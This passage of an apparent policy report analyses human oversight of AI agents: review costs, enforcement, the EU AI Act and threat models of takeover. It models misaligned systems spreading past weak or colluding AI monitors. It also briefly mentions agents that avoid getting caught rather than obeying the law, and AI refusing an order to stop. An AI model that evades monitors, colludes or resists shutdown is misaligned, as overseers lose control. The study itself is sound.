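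The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of 10% or more if governments and organisations add no new AI-specific protections. If governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the probabilities fall, but all 24 stay above 5%, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Burnham's summary, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, lists the five risks that remain at 10% or more with these efforts, and loss of agency is not among them. The panel's average for loss of agency in that scenario is therefore between 5% and about 10%.

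Two of those five are close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. The panel gave 11% to inequality and unemployment, and 11% to the concentration of power among those who own or control advanced AI. The categories overlap, so MIT Sloan warns against adding the percentages.

These estimates show that many specialists take the danger seriously, but they are a poor measure of gradual disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment could take decades, and the survey covers only the period to 2030. A loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in the survey even if people kept all their influence. The experts also judged a general package of protections, so it is unclear from their answers how much they thought oversight rules would help.

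Companies say little about the danger in public. For *Unmitigated?*, the same research team (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies, collected mostly in early 2026. Four companies, all in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk. None acknowledged the concentration of power. A company may recognise a risk without publishing it. Still, a rule requiring banks, shops and manufacturers to judge their own effect on human influence would make them assess something that none of the largest ones has publicly mentioned.

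### An illustration of the joint effect

Nobody has measured how much a limit on delegation would reduce either danger. The following numbers are invented, only to show how the factors combine.

Suppose the rules cover 40% of all delegation to AI, half of the oversight they produce is nominal, and a quarter of the effect is lost because work moves to places without such rules. Unsupervised delegation would then fall by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 15%.

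The calculation also assumes that 30% of takeover risk and 70% of disempowerment risk come from this kind of delegation, and that each risk falls in proportion. The right-hand column shows the result if only a tenth of the oversight is real.

| Illustration | Half the oversight is real | A tenth is real |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation that the rules reach | 40% | 40% |
| Effect that remains after relocation | 75% | 75% |
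| Fall in unsupervised delegation | 15% | 3% |
| Fall in takeover risk | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Fall in disempowerment risk | 10.5% | 2.1% |

These reductions are relative, so a 10% risk of takeover would drop to 9.55% in the better case. The rules reduce both dangers, but modestly. The quality of oversight matters as much as the number of systems covered, since doubling the coverage to 80% would double the effect, and so would making all of the oversight real.

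The weakest part is the assumption that risk falls in proportion. Takeover risk may be concentrated in a few powerful systems. If the rules covered those systems, risk could fall by much more than 4.5%, but if they missed AI companies' internal deployment, it might barely fall at all. The figure for disempowerment is probably too high because it rests on the assumption that delegation is harmless once a person really supervises it, whereas 95 people lost their jobs at the company with five attentive clerks even though its oversight was real.

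If unsupervised delegation doubled every year, a limit that cut it by 15% would delay its growth by just under three months, and one that cut it by 3% would delay it by 16 days. Kulveit and colleagues worry about thresholds beyond which people cannot recover their influence. Either limit would delay reaching such a threshold but would not prevent it unless people used the time to change something else.

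### When the two aims conflict

Protecting against takeover can make disempowerment worse. A government worried about misaligned AI might let only 20 carefully vetted people authorise what the most capable systems do. A group that small is easier to train, protect and hold responsible, but it would also control the most powerful technology in the country. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even if a few operators could control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), liberal democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence.

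Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion about chokepoints, such as the supply of chips and data centres. In a computed example, a small group that controls what the AI needs stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI does not care about people. Well before that point, everyone else stays better off only if the AI cares about them. This creates a dilemma for oversight rules, because overseers have leverage only if they are hard to replace, and they may then use it for themselves.

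The conflict is smaller if several independent groups must all agree. Suppose a dangerous action needs the consent of the company's engineers, a public regulator and a panel of citizens chosen by lot. A misaligned system would have to deceive all three groups, and a faction seeking to misuse the system would have to win them all over. If any one group could approve the action alone, power would be shared just as widely, but a misaligned system could choose the group easiest to persuade. Joint consent therefore serves both aims, although it is slow and gives each group a veto it could abuse.

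Obedience causes another conflict, because people want AI systems to obey their operators to prevent a takeover, but to sometimes refuse them to prevent a coup. *The Manhattan Trap* compares such refusals to soldiers refusing illegal orders, and argues that a superintelligence would need principles that take precedence over its operators' instructions. A drone with such principles might refuse to fire on the protesters in the capital, but a system with misaligned principles could also refuse orders, including an order to stop.

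One way to reduce this conflict is to let a system decline an action but never resist being switched off. The drones would then stay on the ground, which would be enough to thwart the president, and their operators could still shut them down. This solution is incomplete because the president could have engineers retrain the drones or could buy more obedient ones. A person whom the president could not easily replace would still have to refuse.

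Choosing between human and automated monitors raises the conflict again. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89%. The automated check looks far better for preventing a takeover. Using it removes people from one more role, although testers who approve almost everything already had little influence.

Mohseni's model gives a reason to be careful about relying on AI monitors alone. In the model, AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned systems leave some resources to people and misaligned ones keep everything, so misaligned systems spread unless monitors make them lose at least as much as they gain. Suppose aligned systems leave people 20% of the resources, and a misaligned system loses everything if a monitor catches it. If monitors catch 13.6% of misaligned systems, those systems lose 13.6%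 on average, which is less than the 20% they gain, so they still spread. If monitors catch 89%, misaligned systems die out.

That changes if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, because some of them will be misaligned too and let others through. With the same numbers, misaligned systems still die out if they make up less than about 78% of the population, but take over if they make up more. Anthropic measured how often testers and software stopped single commands, not how often they catch misaligned systems, so the percentages only illustrate the argument. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. People meet that condition but miss too much, so a company might use AI monitors from an unrelated developer for routine detection and have people test and replace those monitors. That would need far fewer people than approving every action,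 and it would do little for the 95 clerks.

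## What do the limits cost those who accept them?

Companies have to pay people to approve an agent's actions, and those people's time does not get cheaper as AI improves. Review also slows work and caps how much the company can do. If a limit burdens a company or a country too much, the company or country will look for ways to drop it.

### The price of a 15-minute check

If the cost of human review stays the same, it makes up a larger share of the total as agents get cheaper. Suppose an agent writes a market report for $10, and a person paid $80 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it. The check adds $20, which triples the cost to $30. If the agent's price falls to $5, the reviewed report costs $25, five times as much as an unreviewed one. If it falls to $1, the reviewed report costs $21, or 21 times as much.

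Whether $20 is a lot depends on the alternative. A report that takes a person two hours to write would cost $160 without AI, so even the reviewed version saves more than 80%. A company can easily afford the check compared with what it used to spend, but it may not be able to if a rival sells unreviewed reports for a third of the price.

One reviewer can check 32 reports in an eight-hour day. If the agents write 3,200 reports a day, the company needs 100 reviewers, and adding agents without more reviewers only lengthens the queue. Checking one report in ten would take ten reviewers and add an average of $2 to the cost of each report, but it would leave 90% of the reports unread.

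Review also takes time. If the agent takes five minutes to write a report and the check takes 15, the report takes 20 minutes in total, and an infinitely fast agent would only reduce this to 15. Reports may also have to wait for a reviewer. If they arrive at random, the average wait is 7.5 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time and more than an hour when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. A company that wants quick approvals therefore has to pay reviewers who are often idle.

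### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for checking before they go into the product. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

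To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use. In their main estimate, AI had raised output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. The figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

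The whole company submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and human reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. To comment on the same share as before, human reviewers would have had to comment on almost twice as many pull requests.

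The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, but the missing human review may still have let mistakes through, because developers reverse only those they notice and choose to undo. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Their evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality, but it comes from a company where people still reviewed two-thirds of the changes.

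The study also doesn't show what would have happened if the company had been required to keep its old standard of review. It might have hired more reviewers or grown more slowly. Human review was already a constraint, since AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable changes to get from the first human review to acceptance.

The agent in the market report example kept getting cheaper, but the company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request increased more than tenfold, to roughly $19 in April, though the pull requests also became larger. A 15-minute check at $80 an hour would roughly double that cost, a much smaller increase than fivefold. The price of a given task may fall even as companies spend more on AI for each piece of work they review.

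Human review is also less common where automation is heaviest in public AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that share held steady. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls "fleet operators", it fell below 30%. But people reviewed only about 50% of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the gap reflects who these contributors are.

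### More code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) asked how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They did not compare developers within the same year because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately.

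With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The gains shrank in much the same way for two separate kinds of tool, autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer:

| Stage | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
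| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The 30% figure combines the two gains in the last row. It leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release themselves. The 180% figure includes those agents, so the two figures cover different sets of tools.

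Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They fitted the model to the results for autocomplete. If the output of one stage grows by a factor of *A* and people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

1 / ∛(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25).

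Tripling the amount of code would therefore raise the next stage's output by 53%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 59%. A law requiring human effort at a stage keeps that ceiling in place even after AI could do the work alone.

Demirer and colleagues stress that the model is a simplification, and people can move their effort to wherever work piles up. The model also assumes that AI output is useless until a person reviews it, unless AI has fully automated that stage, so it cannot be used to test whether review is worthwhile. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests had no human review by the end, and most of those presumably still had some value.

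The study also does not separate review from the other work people do before a release, such as designing features, testing them and deciding what users want. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says some of the bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI does badly. Eastwood also reports that AI could reduce the red tape around approvals, and that companies could move staff to the later stages. An oversight rule would add to the approval bottleneck but would not cause the technical ones.

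Some of the output that review holds back may be worth little. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow. Either the extra apps were poor or users had trouble finding them, and faster approval would have fixed neither problem. These figures exclude software that companies build for their own use, where delays may matter more.

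### Does competition favour those who delegate most?

A company can accept an expensive human check if its rivals have one too. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen argues that some rivals won't have one. A tool AI only gives information and leaves people to act on it. Branwen expects agents to outcompete tools because users want results more than advice, and because the person in the loop becomes the slowest part of the process. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the program's speed.

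A human check can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Branwen, by about 2007 players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Once the machine is much better than the player, requiring a person to choose each move lowers the quality of play.

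The essay's most original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can run experiments, look things up and choose which data to learn from. Such a system can also do nothing when acting wouldn't help, so it should perform at least as well as a tool. This is a good argument against limiting AI to giving advice, but a much weaker one against approval rules, because a coding agent in a sandbox can run thousands of tests and learn from them before anyone has to approve a change to the live product.

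Hendrycks generalises the argument with the theory of natural selection, which requires that individuals differ, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies copy and modify the ones that sell. If less supervised agents do better, they will spread even when no company wants less supervision for its own sake. Hendrycks suggests that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law will tend to outperform one told not to break it, because it has more options.

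The argument depends on what the market rewards. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm, as a sign that fast traders cannot keep many people in the loop. In 2012 faulty software cost the firm about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. But Knight Capital then needed a rescue by outside investors, so trading faster than its staff could intervene was also a competitive disadvantage. Hendrycks acknowledges that companies have some economic incentive to make AI safe but thinks the desire for performance outweighs it. That may be true when failures are rare or hurt someone else, but it is less likely when a failure can bankrupt the company within an hour.

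States face similar pressure. Branwen writes that the US Air Force has struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones, and that operational demands are leading those overseers to approve decisions without real review. Branwen concedes that regulation or fear of a rare disaster might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure would remain. Hendrycks also accepts that countries could prevent the competition, but only through unprecedented global coordination.

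### How quickly can a rival pull ahead?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects on society will come only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting on their own as a separate species would.

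If they are right, a company that keeps its reviewers loses less than Branwen and Hendrycks suggest, because a rival gains little from removing its reviewers until it has reorganised everything else. Evidence from software partly supports this. In a study by He and colleagues, developers at a company that did not limit spending on AI tools took ten months to double their output. Demirer and colleagues found that most of the gain disappears before release.

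But organisations can also change by removing people. At the same company, automated review overtook human review within months of the order to double output. Slow organisational change may give a cautious company time, but competition will still push it to give up its checks.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. A rival that stopped reviewing such work would produce more of it, but much of it might be bad. The pressure to drop review should therefore be strongest where software can check the result, as with much code, and weaker where people must judge quality.

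They also object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If a rule keeps a person at the wheel of a car that would drive more safely alone, people die in crashes that the car would have avoided. Those deaths do not appear in the accounts of the company that follows the rule, so a calculation based on reviewers' wages can understate the harm a limit does.

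### When oversight pays for itself

A check pays for itself if the losses it prevents exceed its cost. Suppose, as in the example of the clerk, that 1 action in 200 is harmful and each check costs $20. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions prevents one about every 222 checks, so the checks break even if a harmful action costs about $4,400. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the break-even cost is $20,000. If software has already stopped 89% of harmful actions, the break-even cost is about $40,000 even for a reviewer who catches 90% of the rest.

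Human review is therefore worth its cost for large, irreversible actions but not for routine ones. This supports a threshold that lets an agent buy stationery, but not machinery, without approval. Tired reviewers are also poor value, because they are paid the same per hour and prevent less harm.

Selective checks might have saved money in a small experiment, recounted by Gardhouse and colleagues, in which Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. At $20 each, 50 checks would have cost about as much as the loss, so approving every sale would have been wasteful. Requiring approval only for giveaways and unusual orders would probably have been worth it. The setup already included a second AI agent acting as chief executive, which had worked much better at Anthropic's own offices.

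When a company decides how much to spend on oversight, it mostly considers the losses it would bear itself. If its screening agent wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant bears most of the harm, and if its research agent contributed to a takeover, nearly all of the harm would fall on other people. Companies will therefore spend less on oversight than would be worthwhile for society, which is the main economic reason to require it by law. This calculation doesn't account well for gradual disempowerment, which can continue even if every decision is correct.

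Customers might pay extra for supervised work, and a supplier that can show its oversight works may win contracts that others cannot. But buyers find it hard to tell real oversight from nominal oversight, so they have little reason to pay $20 more for a promise that someone checked the work. Suppliers could make the promise easier to believe by testing their reviewers with planted errors and publishing the results. Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues measured how customers respond to better review. A limit can also drive a customer away, as Anthropic's two prohibitions did with the Pentagon.

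If a shared standard binds every seller of market reports, those who pay for the check are no longer at a competitive disadvantage. Customers bear more of the cost through higher prices, and they may buy fewer reports. A standard can also reduce the cost by specifying in advance which work needs a person. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide which changes may go through without human review, and that they set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. Some of the work would still move to sellers the standard doesn't cover.

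### Why did the EU delay its rules?

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious shared standard so far, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's oversight duties to December 2027 and August 2028. If it did so mainly to stay competitive, then even 27 countries sharing a market find it hard to accept limits that their rivals do not share.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards and other guidance on how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies. It also argued that starting on time under these conditions would significantly raise companies' costs. Without a standard for effective oversight, the supplier of a screening agent has to guess what Article 14 requires, and may have to pay for a second design if it guesses wrong.

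The Commission also faced open pressure over competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at the time, but four months later it proposed the delay as part of a package to reduce the burden of digital rules on business. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June 2026 and presented the amendment as a way to simplify and streamline the rules.

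Late standards explain only part of the amendment. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were available, with the later dates as a backstop. The final law has fixed dates, which make it easier for companies to plan but mean the delay will continue even if the standards are ready early. Other changes are permanent, such as taking machinery out of the Act's direct scope and weakening the duty to train staff in AI. These changes look like an effort to reduce the burden on companies.

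On the other hand, the amendment did not change the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26. If EU governments had thought that human oversight was making companies uncompetitive, they could have weakened those articles. Most plausibly, the missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, while concerns about competitiveness helped determine its length and drove many of the permanent cuts. The delay is therefore only modest evidence that competition defeats oversight rules.

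The Act also disadvantages European suppliers less than the debate suggests. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it applies to providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, and to systems whose output is used there. A Californian company that sells a screening agent to a French employer will have the same duties as a French supplier. The employer is more exposed to foreign competition, because it will have to pay people to oversee the agent and may compete for export orders with manufacturers in countries that require no such oversight.

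## Can the limits be enforced?

A limit on AI autonomy puts honest companies at a disadvantage if their rivals can break it unnoticed. Suppose a country requires a person to approve every payment above €5,000 that an AI agent makes. An inspector visits a company whose agent pays thousands of suppliers and whose five clerks approve the large payments. The inspector has to work out whether the clerks control those payments or only appear to.

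### What an inspector can observe

The agent's permissions are the easiest thing to check. If the company's bank refuses any transfer above €5,000 without a code from a clerk, the inspector can order a €6,000 test payment without the code and see whether the bank refuses it. The bank also keeps its own records, which the company cannot edit. The company can hardly claim that it cannot control its agent. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, holds that for the foreseeable future organisations can decide which actions an agent may take and what information it can reach. But a working limit does not show that anyone looked at the invoice before entering the code. The inspector may also miss a second route to the money, such as a company credit card.

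A log can show who approved what, and when. A company whose log records a failure has a reason to alter it, so the ICO is interested in tamper-evident logs. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the ICO has asked companies for evidence on logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions. In one common design, each entry includes a short code computed from that entry and the previous code, so changing an old entry makes every later code wrong. The company could still rewrite the whole log undetected unless it regularly sends the latest code to an outsider. Even an accurate log omits anything that happened outside the system that keeps it.

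Inspectors can use approval times and staffing to detect nominal oversight. Suppose a company's log lists 3,600 payment approvals a day. Five clerks working eight hours each have 40 seconds per payment. If the inspector finds that a proper check takes three minutes, the company would need 23 clerks. This evidence can show that oversight is inadequate, but not that it is adequate, because 23 clerks can also click without reading. Similarly, a two-second approval almost certainly means that nobody read the invoice, but a clerk who takes three minutes may have been doing something else. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also covers resources. The European Commission explains that developers who follow it must give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. An inspector can check a budget more easily than whether those people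 use good judgement.

The inspector could test whether the clerks notice errors by slipping ten false invoices into the queue, with a safeguard to keep any they miss from reaching the bank, and passing the team if it catches at least six. If each invoice is an independent test, a team that catches 20% of errors would pass less than 1% of the time, and a team that catches 90% would fail less than 1% of the time. To tell a team that catches 90% from one that catches 80%, with at most a 5% chance of a mistake either way, the inspector would need roughly 130 false invoices.

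The clerks may do better than usual if they know the inspector is in the building. The false invoices may also be easier to spot than anything a misaligned agent would submit. And since the automated check in Anthropic's experiment caught far more planted commands than people did, a company could pass the test with no human oversight by having software approve the payments. So the inspector would also have to watch who approves them.

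Another useful test would be to ask the company to stop the agent for a day. This would show whether the stop button works, whether the clerks know how to use it and whether the company can pay its suppliers without the agent. The other tests might not reveal that an office has lost the ability to work by hand.

### Why autonomy is harder to regulate than a product feature

A company can change an AI agent's autonomy with a setting, so a safety authority learns less from inspecting an agent once than from crash-testing one car of a model whose seat belts will stay the same. An inspector might find human approval switched on during a visit, and the company could switch it off the same evening.

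The same is true of weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. An inspector who took the drone apart would learn what it can do, but not what orders its operators will be given later. Suppliers' descriptions don't help much either. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision about each target. Just Security expects contractors to use whatever terms win contracts.

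Companies can also avoid the limits by splitting up tasks. The agent could pay a €40,000 machinery bill in eight instalments of €5,000, none of which needs approval. Banking law has long dealt with this tactic. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. A payment rule could likewise apply to the total paid to one supplier in a month.

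A company that splits a task among several agents is harder to catch. One agent might choose the supplier, another agree the price, a third draft the order and a fourth pay, so that no single decision looks important. Osogami's proposed limit on consecutive actions has the same weakness. If each agent could take 100 actions without human involvement, ten agents taking 90 each could complete 900.

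The approver may not be a person either. A clerk could have a second agent read the requests and click "approve", and the log would still show the clerk's name. The company could require a fingerprint, but that would prove only that a person was present, not that they thought about the payment. Intermediate cases are harder to judge. If an AI writes a two-line summary of each invoice and the clerk reads nothing else, a person still makes the decision, but only from the information the AI included.

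A single certificate of approval therefore cannot show whether an agent is under human control. Inspectors would have to return without warning and examine how each company uses the agent, which would take far more staff than testing a product once.

### Europe's powers and Europe's inspectors

The EU's AI Act gives enforcement powers to national market surveillance authorities, which check that products are safe and lawful. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, these authorities can arrive unannounced, enter business premises, demand documents and datasets and, under certain conditions, see source code. They can also fine companies and take products off the market. The payment agent is not a high-risk system, but the screening agent that ranks job applicants is, so inspectors could check how humans oversee it once the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

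Authorities will need criteria for checking human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective, and technical standards are meant to define what that involves. Gardhouse and colleagues give the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the standards on high-risk systems. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, from Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the first one, EN 18286, in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October. It covers quality management, so it may help a supplier organise its compliance work, but the Commission had not listed a standard on human oversight by that date. Listing matters because the authorities presume that a company following a listed standard meets the duties that standard covers.

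An oversight standard may still leave open the hardest question, which is how effective oversight must be. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the standard on accuracy describes ways to measure it but sets no threshold for selling a system. If the oversight standard took the same approach, it might call for an employer to measure how many errors its recruiters catch without specifying how many is enough.

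Most members of the committee that writes the standards come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but they often lack the money or do not know about the committee. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called in November for the standards to be developed more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

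Suppliers also decide whether their own systems are high-risk, and the Act does not generally require approval before sale. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. An inspector may therefore have to argue about whether the oversight duties apply before checking compliance.

Authority is also divided between national authorities, which enforce the rules for high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises both, but it still relies on national authorities for any coercion on their territory. Suppose the model's developer and an independent software company each sell an agent that screens applicants, and both agents run on the same model. If a flaw in the model made both agents reject good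 applicants, the AI Office would investigate the developer's agent and a national authority would investigate the other, and they would have to share their findings to identify the common cause.

Both will compete for the same few experts. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than police it. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, employs 30 people mostly to study the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice thought that implementing the Act would take 200. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the pay for senior technical staff:

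| Employer | Annual base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000 |

The AI Office cannot match the companies' salaries, but the gap with the British institute suggests that it could pay much more than it does. It is also unclear where the office will get the computing power to test advanced models. Still, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Questioning is a much weaker tool than an unannounced inspection, but the Commission can use it on developers whose agents fall outside the high-risk category.

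### One wrong rejection and four companies

Suppose an employer's screening agent starts rejecting every applicant who took time off to care for a child. One company trained the underlying model, another built the agent, a third supplies the tool that extracts dates from CVs, and the employer chose the agent's settings. The fault could lie with any of them or in how the parts work together, and none of them has all the evidence.

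Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem". The Act assigns duties to the model provider, the system provider and the deployer, on the assumption that each can rely on information from the one before. The company that makes the CV tool has none of these roles, so the Act leaves its cooperation mostly to contracts. Providers must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system, but this may be hard when the harm comes from several components.

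The official file on the agent may also be out of date, because most reporting happens before a system goes on sale and periodic updates may not show how it behaves after an employer connects it to new tools. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to receive ongoing information about how agents behave in use, and suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what authorities already collect.

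People inside the company could fill some of the gaps in enforcement. A recruiter, for example, knows whether anyone reads the applications, and EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act. A rejected applicant can complain to the national authority but cannot sue under the Act. Any lawsuit would have to rely on other laws, which may not cover every company involved. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

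### Using existing law

British regulators are applying laws that predate AI agents. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, published on 30 October 2026, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of individual users. It is a joint statement by the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom.

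On 8 October the ICO disclosed that it had made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents, including the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

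Data protection law can cover incidents inside AI companies that the EU's high-risk rules mostly don't. It can also slowly change how companies behave. Stan reports that ten large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, changed or promised to change how they handle personal data after two years of scrutiny.

On the same day, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents. Rijo counted 30 requests, including ones about audit trails that show what an agent did and whose data it used, and about what developers should tell the companies that use their agents. The answers will inform guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO conceded that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" and that technical and organisational solutions are also needed.

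The CMA's expectations come closer to a duty of human oversight. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the CMA expects businesses to have people regularly review their agents' performance, including prices, refunds and complaint handling. An inspector can ask for records of these reviews and compare them with complaints from customers, who have no reason to make the company look good. But the agent can still act alone between reviews.

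The four regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November about what they expect from companies that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the letter's complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". He approves of the regulators' stance but points out that they are mainly concerned with consumers. He knows of no senior figure in government who has published a position on how public services will deal with agents acting for citizens.

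Existing law already applies to any agent that handles personal data or sells to consumers. Its weakness as a limit on autonomy is that it mostly concerns what the agent does to people. If the payment agent treats suppliers fairly and keeps their data safe, these laws give an inspector little reason to ask whether a clerk approved anything.

### Open models and companies abroad

Some developers release their models openly, so anyone can download and run them. A company could build its own agent around such a model and leave out the approval step. The developer could not see this, change the model or switch it off. An order to withdraw the model could stop new downloads from the developer's website, but it would not remove the copies that people already have.

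Open models therefore weaken rules for suppliers much more than rules for users. A large employer that runs an open model still has a payroll, a bank and an auditor, and the inspector can visit it like any other company. If it built its own screening agent, it would have both a provider's and a deployer's duties under the AI Act, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

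This matters less for gradual disempowerment than for takeover. Gradual disempowerment depends largely on the actions of big organisations, which are easy to find. Takeover could begin with a small group that runs a capable open model without limits, and the authorities may not know the group exists. Cloud companies could help identify such groups as long as powerful agents need a lot of computing, but their help will become less useful as models get cheaper to run.

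The law may apply to companies abroad even when inspectors cannot reach the evidence. For example, a French employer could hire an overseas recruitment firm that uses an AI agent to screen applicants. The AI Act covers the agent, but a French inspector cannot walk into the firm's office to see whether anyone reads the applications, and requesting logs remotely gives the firm time to prepare them.

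Regulators can require foreign companies to admit inspectors as a condition of doing business. American drug inspectors visit foreign factories, and the United States can refuse imports from a factory that turns them away. Europe could similarly bar a foreign screening service that did not admit inspectors. This approach would not work for goods made abroad with the help of unsupervised agents. Border officials could not tell from an imported chair whether a person had approved the manufacturer's payments to its suppliers.

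### Agreements between states

Countries could reduce this problem by adopting the same rules, but they have agreed on very little about human control of AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported that month. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

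US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, nobody can say whether "involved" means approving each strike or choosing an area for a drone to patrol, and neither government can cite a written term that the other has broken.

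Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' published accounts. That promise is clearer because it concerns one decision, but neither account included a way to check it.

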